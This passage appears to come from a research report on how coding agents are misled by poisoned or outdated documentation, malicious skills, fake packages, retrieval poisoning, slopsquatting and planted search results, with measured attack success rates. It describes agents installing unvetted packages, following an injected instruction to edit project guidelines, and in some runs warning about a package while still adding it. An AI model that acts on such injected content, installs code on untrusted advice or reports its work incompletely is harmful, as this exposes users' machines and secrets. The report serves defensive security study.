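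In Claude Code, Sonnet mostly executed examples that looked like routine setup work. It ran four of the 64 skills that tampered with configuration (6.3%) and 14 of the 508 that attacked the package supply chain (2.8%). It ran none of the 82 that sent data out over the network or the 48 that tried to maintain access to the machine. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a model judges an example partly by how ordinary the task seems.

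Every run began with the harmful skill already loaded, so the rates would be lower on a machine with hundreds of skills if the agent rarely chose the harmful one. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better or worse.

#### How the vendors responded

Qu and colleagues reported four vulnerabilities to the companies and projects behind the frameworks. All four acknowledged the reports, and two issued fixes. OpenHands added a warning to its standing instructions that material from a repository is untrusted, and the agent then refused three attacks that had previously worked. Three cases are too few to show how reliable the warning is.

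Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran unattended, so a settings file in the project could approve commands in advance. Google confirmed the flaw. The flaw matters most on automated systems that build and test software, which often hold passwords for live services. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions without asking the user for separate permission.

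In Claude Code, all three models refused more than three-quarters of the test skills. For these skills, it is therefore too strong to say that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth", as security researcher Alon Hertz does in a quote in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026). But much of the code in the skills did something recognisably harmful, such as stealing passwords, and a false package name gives the model much less to notice.

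### A package that did not exist

Context Hub is a service that gives coding agents current documentation for APIs, the interfaces that let programs use services such as online payments. Andrew Ng, the founder of the training firm DeepLearning.AI, launched it about two weeks before the test appeared, according to the InfoWorld story in Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*. Anyone can contribute, according to the project's front page as copied on 20 March 2026 in Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*. A contributor proposes a document on GitHub, and if a maintainer merges it, agents can fetch it on request. To catch a false package name, the maintainer has to check every package name in the document.

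Mickey Shmueli, who develops a competing service called LAP, tested what would happen if a bad guide got through. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes two integration guides, one for the payment company Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide listed a nonexistent package as a requirement. Shmueli served the guides to Claude Code from a local copy of Context Hub, so they never entered the public collection. He ran three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, ten times per guide at each of four effort levels, for a total of 240 runs, or 40 for each combination of model and guide.

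| Model | Fake package in code and dependency list: Plaid | Stripe | Project guidelines changed: Plaid | Stripe | User warned: Plaid | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Sonnet | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Opus | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, added the fake package to the project every time and never warned the user. Opus, the most capable, never added it. Sonnet fell between them, adding it in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. In some runs Sonnet warned about the package but still added it to the list of dependencies, so a warning in the agent's reply doesn't mean the files are clean. An automated build that installs everything on the list would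 install the fake package despite the warning.

Testing with invented package names gives a result that is easier to interpret than testing for insecure code. A model may write an insecure function without seeing a bad example, but it would almost never invent the same package name as the guide. If that name appears in the project, it almost certainly came from the guide.

Two features of the test may make the agents look more gullible than they would be in ordinary use. The agent's standing instructions were to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, and the Stripe request repeated the order to follow it, so an agent that copied the package was doing what the user had asked. The guides also included an instruction to add the fake package to CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidelines that Claude Code reads. Only an AI system would normally act on that file, so this part of the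 guide is closer to prompt injection than to false advice. Opus changed the guidelines in 15 runs and used the package in none, but these two counts measure different things.

The change to the guidelines could still do more lasting harm. Developers usually share that file along with the code, so everyone who works on the project receives it. Their agents may then treat the false requirement as a project rule long after anyone last looked at the original guide.

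No one installed anything in the test. The packages did not exist, so an install command would have returned an error. An attacker would have to register a package's name before the same command would download the attacker's code. Documentation written in good faith can create the same risk if it names a package that nobody has registered.

The test also doesn't show whether the maintainers would have accepted the guides, because Shmueli never submitted them. LAP reports that several proposed security fixes had received no review while new documentation was often merged within hours, and that a vulnerability report of 12 March had no public reply. This suggests a hurried process, but LAP is a competitor, and one of its criticisms is doubtful. The post says that Context Hub had no SECURITY.md, the file that explains how to report vulnerabilities, but the copy Ecosyste.ms made on 20 March,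 the first day of Shmueli's audit, lists one. The conflict of interest affects the figures for the three models less, because they don't depend on the review process and a script produced them by searching the files for the exact package name.

A flaw in a similar service, Context7, shows why the distinction between advice and injection matters for a fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 let the maintainers of a software library write rules for AI assistants and passed them on unfiltered. Upstash, the company behind Context7, published a fix in February 2026. A service can remove or restrict a separate channel for instructions without losing its documentation, but it can't do the same with package names, because a guide to a package is of little use without them.

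### Steering a model toward a chosen package

Shmueli and Qu and colleagues all gave the agent the poisoned document. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) also measured how often a retriever would find poisoned documents among many sound ones. They built knowledge bases from public collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code. They then altered some documents about popular packages to rank highly in retrieval and recommend a different package, usually one with a similar name.

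The retriever passed ten documents to the model with each programming request. An attack succeeded only if the model's code imported the chosen package, and a mention in a comment did not count. The researchers used 80% of their collected requests to prepare the poisoned documents and tested them on the other 20%, so the poison had to work on unseen requests, although these came from the same collections.

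The table gives simple averages of the published success rates, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Each rate is for one package name.

| Model | Python, 12 names | Rust, 5 names | JavaScript, 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% (0–27%) | 17% (6–29%) | 2% (0–5%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% (12–68%) | 39% (10–63%) | 8% (5–10%) |
| GPT-4o | 27% (0–47%) | 41% (10–67%) | 8% (1–12%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% (0–53%) | 32% (10–65%) | 4% (0–10%) |
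| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% (0–27%) | 24% (6–47%) | 10% (4–16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% (0–33%) | 68% (50–96%) | 12% (5–14%) |

The success rates above 50% that Ye and colleagues emphasise are peaks. For matplotlib, a popular charting package, the rate was 68% with GPT-4o mini, 10% with GPT-4o and 3% with GPT-4 Turbo. Their text also gives 51% for DeepSeek-R1, but the highest rate in their results for that model is 46.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the more resistant models in Python and by far the least resistant in Rust, so a model's resistance in one language doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another.

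Individual rates are also imprecise. The rates for the charting package seaborn are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test requests per name, so a single request would move the rate by nearly seven percentage points. Some patterns are still clear enough. Misspelled versions of well-known names were imported less often, probably because the models corrected the spelling. Even when the researchers put the word "malware" in the name, the six models in the table imported the package in 20% to 53% of their answers.

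#### How little poison the attack needed

For each Python or Rust target, the altered documents made up 0.02% to 0.27% of the knowledge base. For JavaScript, they made up 0.8% to 2.8%. Most of a knowledge base is irrelevant to any given request, so the altered documents' share of the relevant documents matters more. When the request is about charts, for example, they compete only with other documents about charts.

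Ye and colleagues varied the share of altered documents among those that mentioned matplotlib, using DeepSeek-V3 as the model. The attack's success rate began to rise once that share passed about 3%, when altered documents made up 0.01% of the whole knowledge base. With the standard amount of poison, the ten documents that reached the model included four to nine altered ones for the Python and Rust targets, and about two for JavaScript. This may partly explain why JavaScript was harder to attack. The researchers also point to the many ways JavaScript programs can load a package.

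A larger knowledge base would not necessarily protect its users, because the number of documents an attacker must alter or add depends on how much the knowledge base contains about the targeted topic. A thousand times as many documents would make advice about matplotlib no harder to poison if none of the extra documents covered it. Popular topics are harder to take over than obscure ones because the attacker has to alter or add far more documents.

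#### Plain recommendations

Ye and colleagues had tuned the altered documents to influence retrievers and models, but they also tested untuned documents with a single plain recommendation of the false package. Across the 12 Python names, GPT-4o mini imported the package in an average of 13% of cases with the untuned documents, compared with 33% with the tuned ones. This suggests that ordinary bad documentation can also lead models to import the wrong package.

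Retrieval accounts for part of the difference. Only two or three of the ten documents in the prompt were altered when the recommendation was plain, compared with about six after tuning. The model therefore sometimes chose the false package even when most of the documents it had read did not recommend it.

These were older models that answered each request once and could not look packages up. A current agent could check whether a package exists, who published it and how many people use it before importing it. In the Context Hub test, Opus avoided the fake package in all 80 runs, even though the user had told it to follow the guide. Checking whether the name exists would have exposed that package, but it would not expose a malicious package that an attacker had already registered under that name.

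## Outdated documentation and package names nobody owns

In the experiments described so far, someone deliberately made the advice false. Ordinary documentation can become just as harmful without an attacker, because it refers to things its authors don't control. A page may name a function in another team's library, a package in a public registry or a download URL. Any of these can go out of use or change hands while the page stays the same.

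### Advice that was right when it appeared

When the maintainers of a library want to replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which means it still works but they advise against using it and may remove it later. Tutorials, forum answers and copies of the old manual still recommend it. The effect on an agent that follows this outdated advice depends on how the old function fails.

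If the maintainers have removed the function, the code stops with an error. The agent can read the error and look for the replacement, so the usual harm is lost time. But the repair can introduce another fault. In *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research for a simple web application. The code failed when Park ran it, and the assistant's fix was to install a package that did not exist.

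An outdated security method is more dangerous because it often keeps working. One function in the benchmark by Geng and colleagues creates 1,024-bit encryption keys, a length that was once standard. A program with such keys still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes ordinary tests. An old tutorial that recommends this length gave good advice when it was published, and readers can't tell from its wording that the advice is now outdated. Retrievers that score only relevance will rank an old page that fits the request exactly above a newer one that fits it less well. Corrections also come slowly, as Jallow and Bugiel found for cryptographic snippets on Stack Overflow.

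Recent documentation can be wrong in the same way. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found 32 llms.txt files stating that CCBot, the crawler Common Crawl uses to archive the web, was not allowed. Common Crawl was able to check robots.txt, the file that sets a site's rules for crawlers, for 31 of the 32 sites. None blocked CCBot entirely, although 11 excluded it from a few pages.

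Some of these publishers may have thought that llms.txt was the place to refuse crawlers. That can't explain the llms.txt file of one company, ProForm, which lists CCBot as blocked under a heading about the status of robots.txt in June 2026. By mid-August, ProForm's robots.txt allowed every crawler. Either the rules had changed within weeks or the description was never right, and someone reading only llms.txt could not have noticed the mismatch.

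### Install commands for unregistered names

Outdated documentation becomes a security problem when it names a package or domain that a stranger can register. In August 2026, news outlets reported a study of this problem by Alon Hertz and other researchers at the company Pandex. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) gives the main figures. The researchers checked 6,214 working websites run by big technology firms, defence contractors and other Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt (a longer version). Of these files, 120, each on a different site, named at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Those 120 files contained 227 install commands in total.

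About one file in 69 was therefore affected. If no site had more than the two standard files, between 1.9% and 2.9% of sites were affected. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives slightly higher totals for the files and references, but the difference is too small to matter here.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several reasons that names end up unowned, including human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that a model had made up. The unowned package names were spread across six registries, including PyPI and npm. The unowned domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses at hosting services. A lapsed domain can be as dangerous as an unowned package name, because some install instructions involve downloading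 a script from a web address and running it immediately. If the company closes and somebody else buys the address, anyone who follows the old instructions will run whatever script the new owner puts there.

To find out whether anyone still followed these instructions, the researchers registered some of the vacant names and published harmless packages that only sent them a signal when a machine installed one. A machine at a Fortune 500 company sent a signal in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large firms and startups. Tom's Hardware reports that the first signal came after four minutes. The two times are compatible if that signal came from somewhere else. Automated security scanners also examine new packages soon after publication, so a signal within minutes is weak evidence that an agent followed documentation.

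#### What the process records show

An operating system records which program started which, and the test packages reported the process that had triggered each install. According to Heaton, these records pointed to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. This is unusually direct evidence that agents inside companies install packages that no one at the vendor controls, because a registry's download count can't distinguish an agent from a person or a scanner.

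The records identify the agent software but not necessarily the model, because people can run Claude Code with other companies' models, as Qu and colleagues did. They don't show whether a person approved the command. They also don't prove that the agent took the name from an llms.txt file, since the same wrong name might appear in the vendor's ordinary manual or in the user's project files.

The most important gap is that the researchers could not detect agents that declined to install the package. If they had seen 40 installs, for example, the compliance rate would be 80% if 50 agents had read the instructions, but only 0.1% if 40,000 had. The study shows that the whole chain from reading to harm can occur in real companies, which no laboratory test had shown, but it gives no rate for any of the steps. It also covers only the names the researchers chose to register, so it can't show how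 many installs the other vacant names would have received.

#### No instruction to filter out

Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't require anyone to write a malicious instruction. The vendor wrote an ordinary install command in good faith, and it becomes harmful only when a stranger later registers the package name. The text of the page doesn't change, so a filter that searches it for malicious instructions won't find any. Training a model to distrust instructions from strangers doesn't help much either, because the instruction comes from the vendor whose product the user asked for.

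The attacker's task is also easier than in the earlier experiments, because a trusted site has already published the advice and agents may already be following it. The attacker only has to notice that the package name is unclaimed and register it, usually for free. After that, a simple lookup will find the package, which, as Park warns, can give a developer false confidence.

According to Tom's Hardware, the Pandex team found that someone had already used the method with real malware. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), a 24 July entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, may describe the same case. It concerns an npm package that was presented as a fix for the login service Clerk, contained no working code and contacted an outside server during installation. It is unclear who registered the package. Schneier expects more such cases and compares the potential damage to that of the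 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates to reach its customers.

### How many of these files exist, and who reads them

Common Crawl collected 584,107 non-empty llms.txt and llms-full.txt files in July 2026. It drew a random sample only from sites it could already fetch without trouble, and about 11.7% of the llms.txt addresses it tried returned a text file. The share is higher on sites whose readers are likely to be programmers. The directory APIs.io surveyed companies that offer APIs and found llms.txt on 7,588 of the 26,886 sites that answered, or 28% (*Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt*, 2026).

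The Pandex rate of one file in 69 should not be applied to Common Crawl's whole collection, where it would give roughly 8,500 files with vacant names. Common Crawl did not check whether the packages named in its files exist, and most of the files are not software documentation. Site-building services and plugins generated more than two-thirds of the files from templates, and Wix alone accounts for 41%. Another 2.5% are placeholder pages for domains for sale. Files like these are unlikely to include instructions for installing a package.

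Most llms.txt files also go unread. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* is based on server logs, which record every request a site receives. An error in a typical small business's file is therefore probably harmless. Errors matter in the few files that belong to widely used software, and the Pandex study concentrated on large companies, some of which publish such software.

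In Common Crawl's census, a search for prompt injections flagged ten files as serious, and analysts who read them judged four to be genuine. One was a security researcher's labelled trap and two were jokes, and all four writers seem to have been making a point. Genuine injections therefore appeared in about one file in 146,000, compared with one in 69 that had a vacant name. The ratio between these figures means little, because they come from different kinds of site and the search would have missed injections with unusual wording. But for this type of file, mistakes seem to be a much more common source of danger than planted instructions.

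Many publishers evidently don't read what they put out. Common Crawl found traces of a chatbot in 1.4% of the files, most often an unfilled bracketed placeholder for the company's name. Another 287 files contained citation markers from copied ChatGPT answers. A publisher who overlooks a placeholder is unlikely to notice a plausible but nonexistent package name.

### Package names that models invent

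Language models sometimes make up package names. A model learns from thousands of real names how they are built, so when it fails to produce a suitable real one, it may join familiar parts into a new name. Attackers can register such a name to catch the people and agents who try to install it, a practice called slopsquatting. The term adapts "typosquatting", in which attackers register common misspellings of real names.

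The largest measurement is by Spracklen and colleagues, who examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. As Park summarises their results, commercial models invented packages at a rate of about 5% and open models at about 22%. The samples contained more than 205,000 different invented names. Later work found that different models often invent the same names. This overlap matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because a name that many models produce will keep bringing in new victims.

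Park tested whether agents do better than models that answer without tools. A model wrote 100 web-programming tasks, each combining at least four specialised areas and asking for the latest Python libraries. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved them. Most answers had no invented package names, but answers to tasks that called for several new libraries sometimes had two to four. Park then picked the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor. Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which had extra tools for looking up current documentation and searching the web, invented fewer still but did not avoid them entirely.

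Search plausibly helps, since it gives an agent a chance to discover its mistake. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Park chose the ten tasks on which the plain models had done worst. Some of their high counts were probably bad luck, and the same models might also have done better on a second run.

Park's counting method probably inflates the totals as well. For example, it counts "opentelemetry" as an invented package. OpenTelemetry is a real monitoring project, and Python programs import its code under that name, but the packages to install have longer names. Code that imports it is therefore correct, although an agent that tried to install a package under the short name could still go wrong. Some of the false names may also have come from the tasks. Park's overview of the tasks includes "WaveSocket", and Park's report later gives the same combination of words as an example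 of an agent's invention. If the name came from the task, the agent was repeating a mistake in the user's request.

All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents search more readily and run their code more often, so their finished programs probably contain fewer invented package names. Measuring any reduction would require a comparable test of 2026 models.

#### How one invented name spread

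An invented package name does little harm in a single answer that somebody corrects the same day, but it becomes dangerous once it enters documentation, because other agents then read it as fact. Eriksen, writing for the security company Aikido, traced one case from start to finish in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*.

Eriksen searched for packages that people recommend but nobody has published. The search covered npx commands, which fetch a package from npm and run it in one step. The name react-codeshift kept turning up. It seems to be a blend of two real tools for updating old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single change to a public code repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. At least two of them told the agent to run the nonexistent package.

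By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name, the command had spread from that one change to 237 repositories. About a hundred were direct copies of the original collection, one user had put the skill into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Apparently none of these people had checked whether the package existed. The copies did not reach any major project, so the number of repositories is better evidence of how easily such an error spreads than of how many people it endangered.

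Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the day of publication and 12 over the next five days. New packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads at first, from scanners and from services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen concludes that the later 12 came from agents following the skill. That is a reasonable guess, but npm's counts don't show who downloaded a package, and some of the 12 could have come from a curious developer or a late scanner. The process records in the Pandex study are stronger evidence on this point.

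People might not have done better. npx prompts for confirmation before it fetches an unfamiliar package, and Eriksen expects most developers to agree as readily as an agent does. Still, *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) is right that automation removes a chance to catch the error, because when software picks and installs a package by itself, nobody notices that the name looks odd.

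### What publishers can do

The publisher of a document is best placed to prevent this kind of harm, because one correction protects every agent that reads the page afterwards. TechRadar expects publishers to correct their documentation before agents change how they treat it. The basic step is to extract every package name, domain and download address from the documentation and check that each one exists and belongs to the right owner.

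Eriksen advises checking who published a package as well as whether it exists, because a stranger may already have taken a vacant name. A publisher could record the expected owner of each name and have the test flag any change. The test has to run regularly because a name that was safe at publication can lapse a year later.

If nobody owns a package name that a page mentions by mistake, the publisher should register the name as well as correct the page. Correcting the page doesn't fix the copies that other people have made, as the 237 repositories show. Once Eriksen owned the name, every copy of the faulty command led to a harmless placeholder. For the same reason, a company that renames a package or closes a product should keep the old package name and domain for as long as anyone might follow an old instruction. It should also register the name of a planned package before any documentation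 mentions it.

Old but accurate pages need a date and the version of the software they describe, both placed close to each example. Many retrieval systems split a long page into pieces and pass on only the piece that matches the request, so a warning at the top may never reach the model. ProForm's dated description of its crawler rules was wrong two months later, so readers can use a date only to judge how much checking a page needs. If a method has become unsafe, withdrawing the page or replacing the example with the current method is better than leaving the old code under a warning, since warnings on Stack Overflow did not stop developers from copying insecure snippets.

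Someone inside the company needs to be responsible for the files that software generates. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) reports that 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies publish an llms.txt file and that none has a control that would detect a change to it. An outside audit can hardly rule out private monitoring, so "none" may be too strong, but the file is easy to forget because people rarely open it. Template makers could make many of the corrections, since two Wix templates alone account for 30% of the files in Common Crawl's census. Correcting a widely used template can repair more files than thousands of publishers working separately would.

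## Search results, repositories and forum answers made to be found

Publishers can correct only their own pages, but an agent that searches for a library or a fix also opens pages by strangers. Anyone can publish a tutorial, a code repository or a forum answer on the open web, and doing so takes little effort, unlike getting material into a fixed knowledge base. The hard part is getting an agent to open one page out of millions.

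### How an agent finds a library or a fix

When a project no longer builds after an update, a coding agent might search for the error, read the list of results and open a few. For *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas recorded this process in ChatGPT by sending its API 651 questions about home internet service with web search switched on. For each question, the model received 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. It never cited a page that its search had not returned.

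Similarity in meaning affected the ranking more than shared words did, but together they explained little of the order. The rest came from signals the researchers could not observe. For the queries ChatGPT wrote, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50, so a developer who checks an agent's advice on Google may see mostly different pages. When the researchers asked the same question twice on one day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%. The test used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and consumer questions, so the percentages may differ for a coding agent.

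Agents also search GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Repository search shows the "best match" first by default, according to GitHub's *Sorting through Search Results* (2013). Users can also sort repositories by stars (a kind of public bookmark), forks (copies other users have made) or latest update, according to the current help page, GitHub's *Sorting search results*. They can sort issues, the threads where people report problems with a project, by the number of comments or reactions. None of these signals shows that the code is safe. A long thread may only mean that many people have the same problem, and a harmful fix can appear a few comments below a sound one.

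Some evidence suggests that agents don't test straight after reading. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 real coding sessions. Agents mostly consulted documentation on their own initiative, and only 7.5% of their interactions with it followed a failure. After they consulted it, the odds that they ran a test within the next three recorded actions were about 61% lower than at comparable points in a session. The study covers files in the project, not web pages, and can't show that reading caused the difference. If agents treat web pages the same way, they may often build on an example for a while before finding out whether it works.

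### Optimising pages for search engines and AI answers

Search engine optimisation means changing a page so that search engines rank it higher. Most of it is ordinary marketing, but SC Media describes search engine poisoning, in which attackers use it to push malicious pages to the top of the results. A newer form, generative engine optimisation, aims to get a page cited or recommended in an AI system's answer.

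Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies of this newer practice and split the chance of a citation into three factors:

P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved, given search) × P(cited, given retrieved).

The first two factors roughly correspond to the probability that an agent reads the advice. Most experiments measure only the third, because the researchers give the page directly to the model. The field's best-known figure, a gain of "up to 40%", comes from such a test, so it doesn't show whether a search would have found the page. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five pages per question and rewrote one of them. With the most successful rewrite, the page's share of the answer, weighted by position, rose from 19.3% to 27.2%.

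Later tests were less favourable. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting methods in several subject areas, and only three of the 54 combinations had a significant positive effect. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) included the retrieval step, using a collection of 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body of pages to suit AI answers reduced their citations by about 6%, because they did worse in retrieval and ranking. Martinez concludes that no technique in the reviewed studies reliably gets a page discovered across platforms and over time.

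Chen and Koudas show why marketers may believe otherwise. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, because websites that already attract many citations use such blocks more often. Compared with other pages on the same website, pages with the block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Among pages on the same website, how often ChatGPT's search retrieved a page and placed it near the top explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the properties of the page itself explained 2.8%. Part of that gap exists because ChatGPT can't cite a page it hasn't retrieved, but it still suggests that editing a page gives its author only limited control.

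Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search strongly favours third-party sources over companies' own pages, while Google's mix is more balanced. Gemini fit this pattern in the 2026 data, with 83% of its citations going to third-party sites, but ChatGPT gave 64% of its citations to the internet providers' own sites. For a programming question, the equivalent choice is between a library's own manual and a blog post about the library, which is much easier for a stranger to write.

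### Tests with planted pages

When a misleading page appears in search results, its effect depends heavily on the model and on how the system searches. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 harmless questions, adding one unreliable page to real search results each time. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer in 90.5% of cases when it received a single list of results and could not search further, compared with 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could decide for itself when to search.

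False information worked better than injected commands. In a research system that breaks a question down and reviews its findings, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 9.4% of the cases with an injected command and 77.2% of those with misinformation. Qu and colleagues found something similar for skills: blunt orders failed, but harmful examples sometimes worked.

The rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical bad page. The researchers kept only test cases that had already misled a small model, and they set each case after the models' training data ended, so the models had little knowledge of their own to check it against. An agent looking up a library released last month is in a similar position.

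GPT-4.1-mini failed 36.7% of the time when it had to make nine searches, compared with 74.3% when it could stop earlier. But only the first search returned the false page. Extra searches would probably help less if the same false claim appeared on many pages.

An attacker may also be able to use a page that agents already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were ones the public can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, and some came up repeatedly for different questions on the same topic. The researchers simulated adding a short false recommendation to one such page. When the search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the recommended item.

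The same group got a much lower figure in a test based on a real online community. With 460 questions about medical supplements and one altered page, the agents recommended a fake compound about 10% of the time. None of the questions were about programming, so neither rate can be applied directly to coding agents. The finding that the same editable pages recur is more likely to apply to them, since many programmers run into the same errors and find them discussed in the same few threads.

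Familiar names can also influence recommendations. Chen and Koudas gave product descriptions to ChatGPT's model under different brand names and told it the names were random. The same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. This may help explain why attackers often imitate established projects.

Laboratory work on code retrieval shows that attackers can manipulate how a system ranks results. In *RAG-Pull*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) altered programming requests, stored code or both in ways that a human reader would not notice. The system retrieved the malicious code in up to 100% of cases, and that code reached the model's output in up to 99.44%. The near-perfect results required control over both the user's request and the stored code. The attacker must also be able to query the retriever's embedding model, which is harder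 to arrange against a commercial search engine.

### The fake Solana interfaces

In the best-known incident, in November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT to help write a trading bot for Solana, a blockchain, and the answer recommended a fraudulent API. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reports that the trader lost $2,500 within 30 minutes of using it. The code sent the trader's private key, the secret that controls a wallet, to the API. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the trader had used their main wallet and blamed haste for the mistake. A well-designed program signs transactions on the user's own machine, so code that sent the key to an API should have been a warning.

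Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the recommendation on poisoned training data. Another firm, Scam Sniffer, pointed to a GitHub user who had created several repositories in recent months, apparently to influence AI models. There is no other evidence for the training-data explanation. CryptoSlate's editors noted that a screenshot of the answer included a "sources" section, which indicates a live web search. Dong and colleagues likewise attribute the code to a GitHub page that the search returned. The fraudulent domain was also only two months old, so it had little time to enter the training data of a model already in use. Live search is therefore a much better supported explanation, although the public evidence is a screenshot rather than a record of what the model read.

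*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a July 2025 report by the security company Netcraft, describes a larger campaign around a fake Solana interface called SolanaApis. The attacker promoted the interface in blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake accounts, with biographies, photographs and a history of coding activity, shared a project that contained it. Developers who used the interface sent their transactions to the attacker's wallet. The interface's name closely resembles that of the GitHub user in the 2024 case, so the two may be the same operation, but Netcraft doesn't mention the earlier loss.

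Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools such as Cursor. This is good evidence that the campaign reached real software, but weaker evidence that an AI tool supplied the code, because a developer who uses Cursor can still paste an example from a tutorial by hand. Netcraft also says that the attacker built the accounts to get into AI training data and that the copied projects are now feeding back into it, but it is inferring both the attacker's purpose and what AI companies collect. SC Media describes the target more cautiously as training data or search functions, and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) says it is unclear how well such efforts work.

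The tutorials and forum answers could have done harm without any AI system, since they also reached people who search for themselves. They could also mislead an agent that tries to confirm what it has read, because it could find the same interface in a tutorial, a forum and several repositories that all came from one attacker.

### FakeGit and the test of three assistants

FakeGit is a long-running campaign that spreads malware through fake GitHub projects. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by Island, which sells a secure web browser, counts about 7,600 malicious repositories from some 6,600 accounts. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to an outside service such as email or a database. The README files presented the malware as the project's normal download. When run, the malware stole passwords and active login sessions.

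Some repositories imitated real projects or developers. One with 63 stars copied the name of a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000. Island also found over 600 listings for the malicious projects in public registries of skills and MCP servers, and some of these reproduced the README and its download link. Island could not determine whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the registries had collected them automatically. In either case, a registry entry copied from a project's README is not independent evidence that the project is genuine.

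Island measured more than 14 million downloads across about 200 of the repositories, an average of roughly 70,000 each. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* points out that not every download led to an infection. Many of the downloads may have been automated, since the most popular AI-themed repository Island lists had only 90 stars.

To find out whether AI assistants would discover these repositories by themselves, Island asked three of them for tools without supplying a link:

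| Assistant | Request | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A free skill for writing cinematic prompts, with installation instructions | Recommended a genuine repository, but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions |
| Gemini | A free MCP server for the retailer Walmart | Recommended a malicious repository first |
| ChatGPT | The same Walmart request | Listed the same malicious repository among three options and called it the best starting point |

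In other runs, Claude Code inspected the malicious repository more closely, recognised the danger and refused to recommend it. Island doesn't report how many runs it made or how many failed, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The requests were also unusually narrow. There may be few genuine projects that offer a free Walmart server, so a fake one would have little competition in the ranking. The official project for a popular library would be much harder to displace.

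In the published examples, the assistants gave the user a link or instructions, but the user would still have had to download and run the file. Claude Code's answer repeated instructions that told the user to click past a security warning. The tests show that assistants can find and recommend the malware, but Island identifies no infection that began with such a recommendation. An agent with permission to install tools could download and run the file itself.

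### Malicious packages offered as fixes

Attackers can use issue threads to target people with a specific problem more precisely. *Solana FakeFix* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026), a report from the security company JFrog, describes 20 malicious packages on npm and PyPI that imitated tools for Solana developers, along with five from a separate campaign. One GitHub user opened nine issues in different projects, recommending one of the packages as a community-maintained replacement for a Solana library. The user claimed that it fixed build and type errors, and included a command for switching to it. Installing it exposed wallet keys, passwords for cloud services and other secrets.

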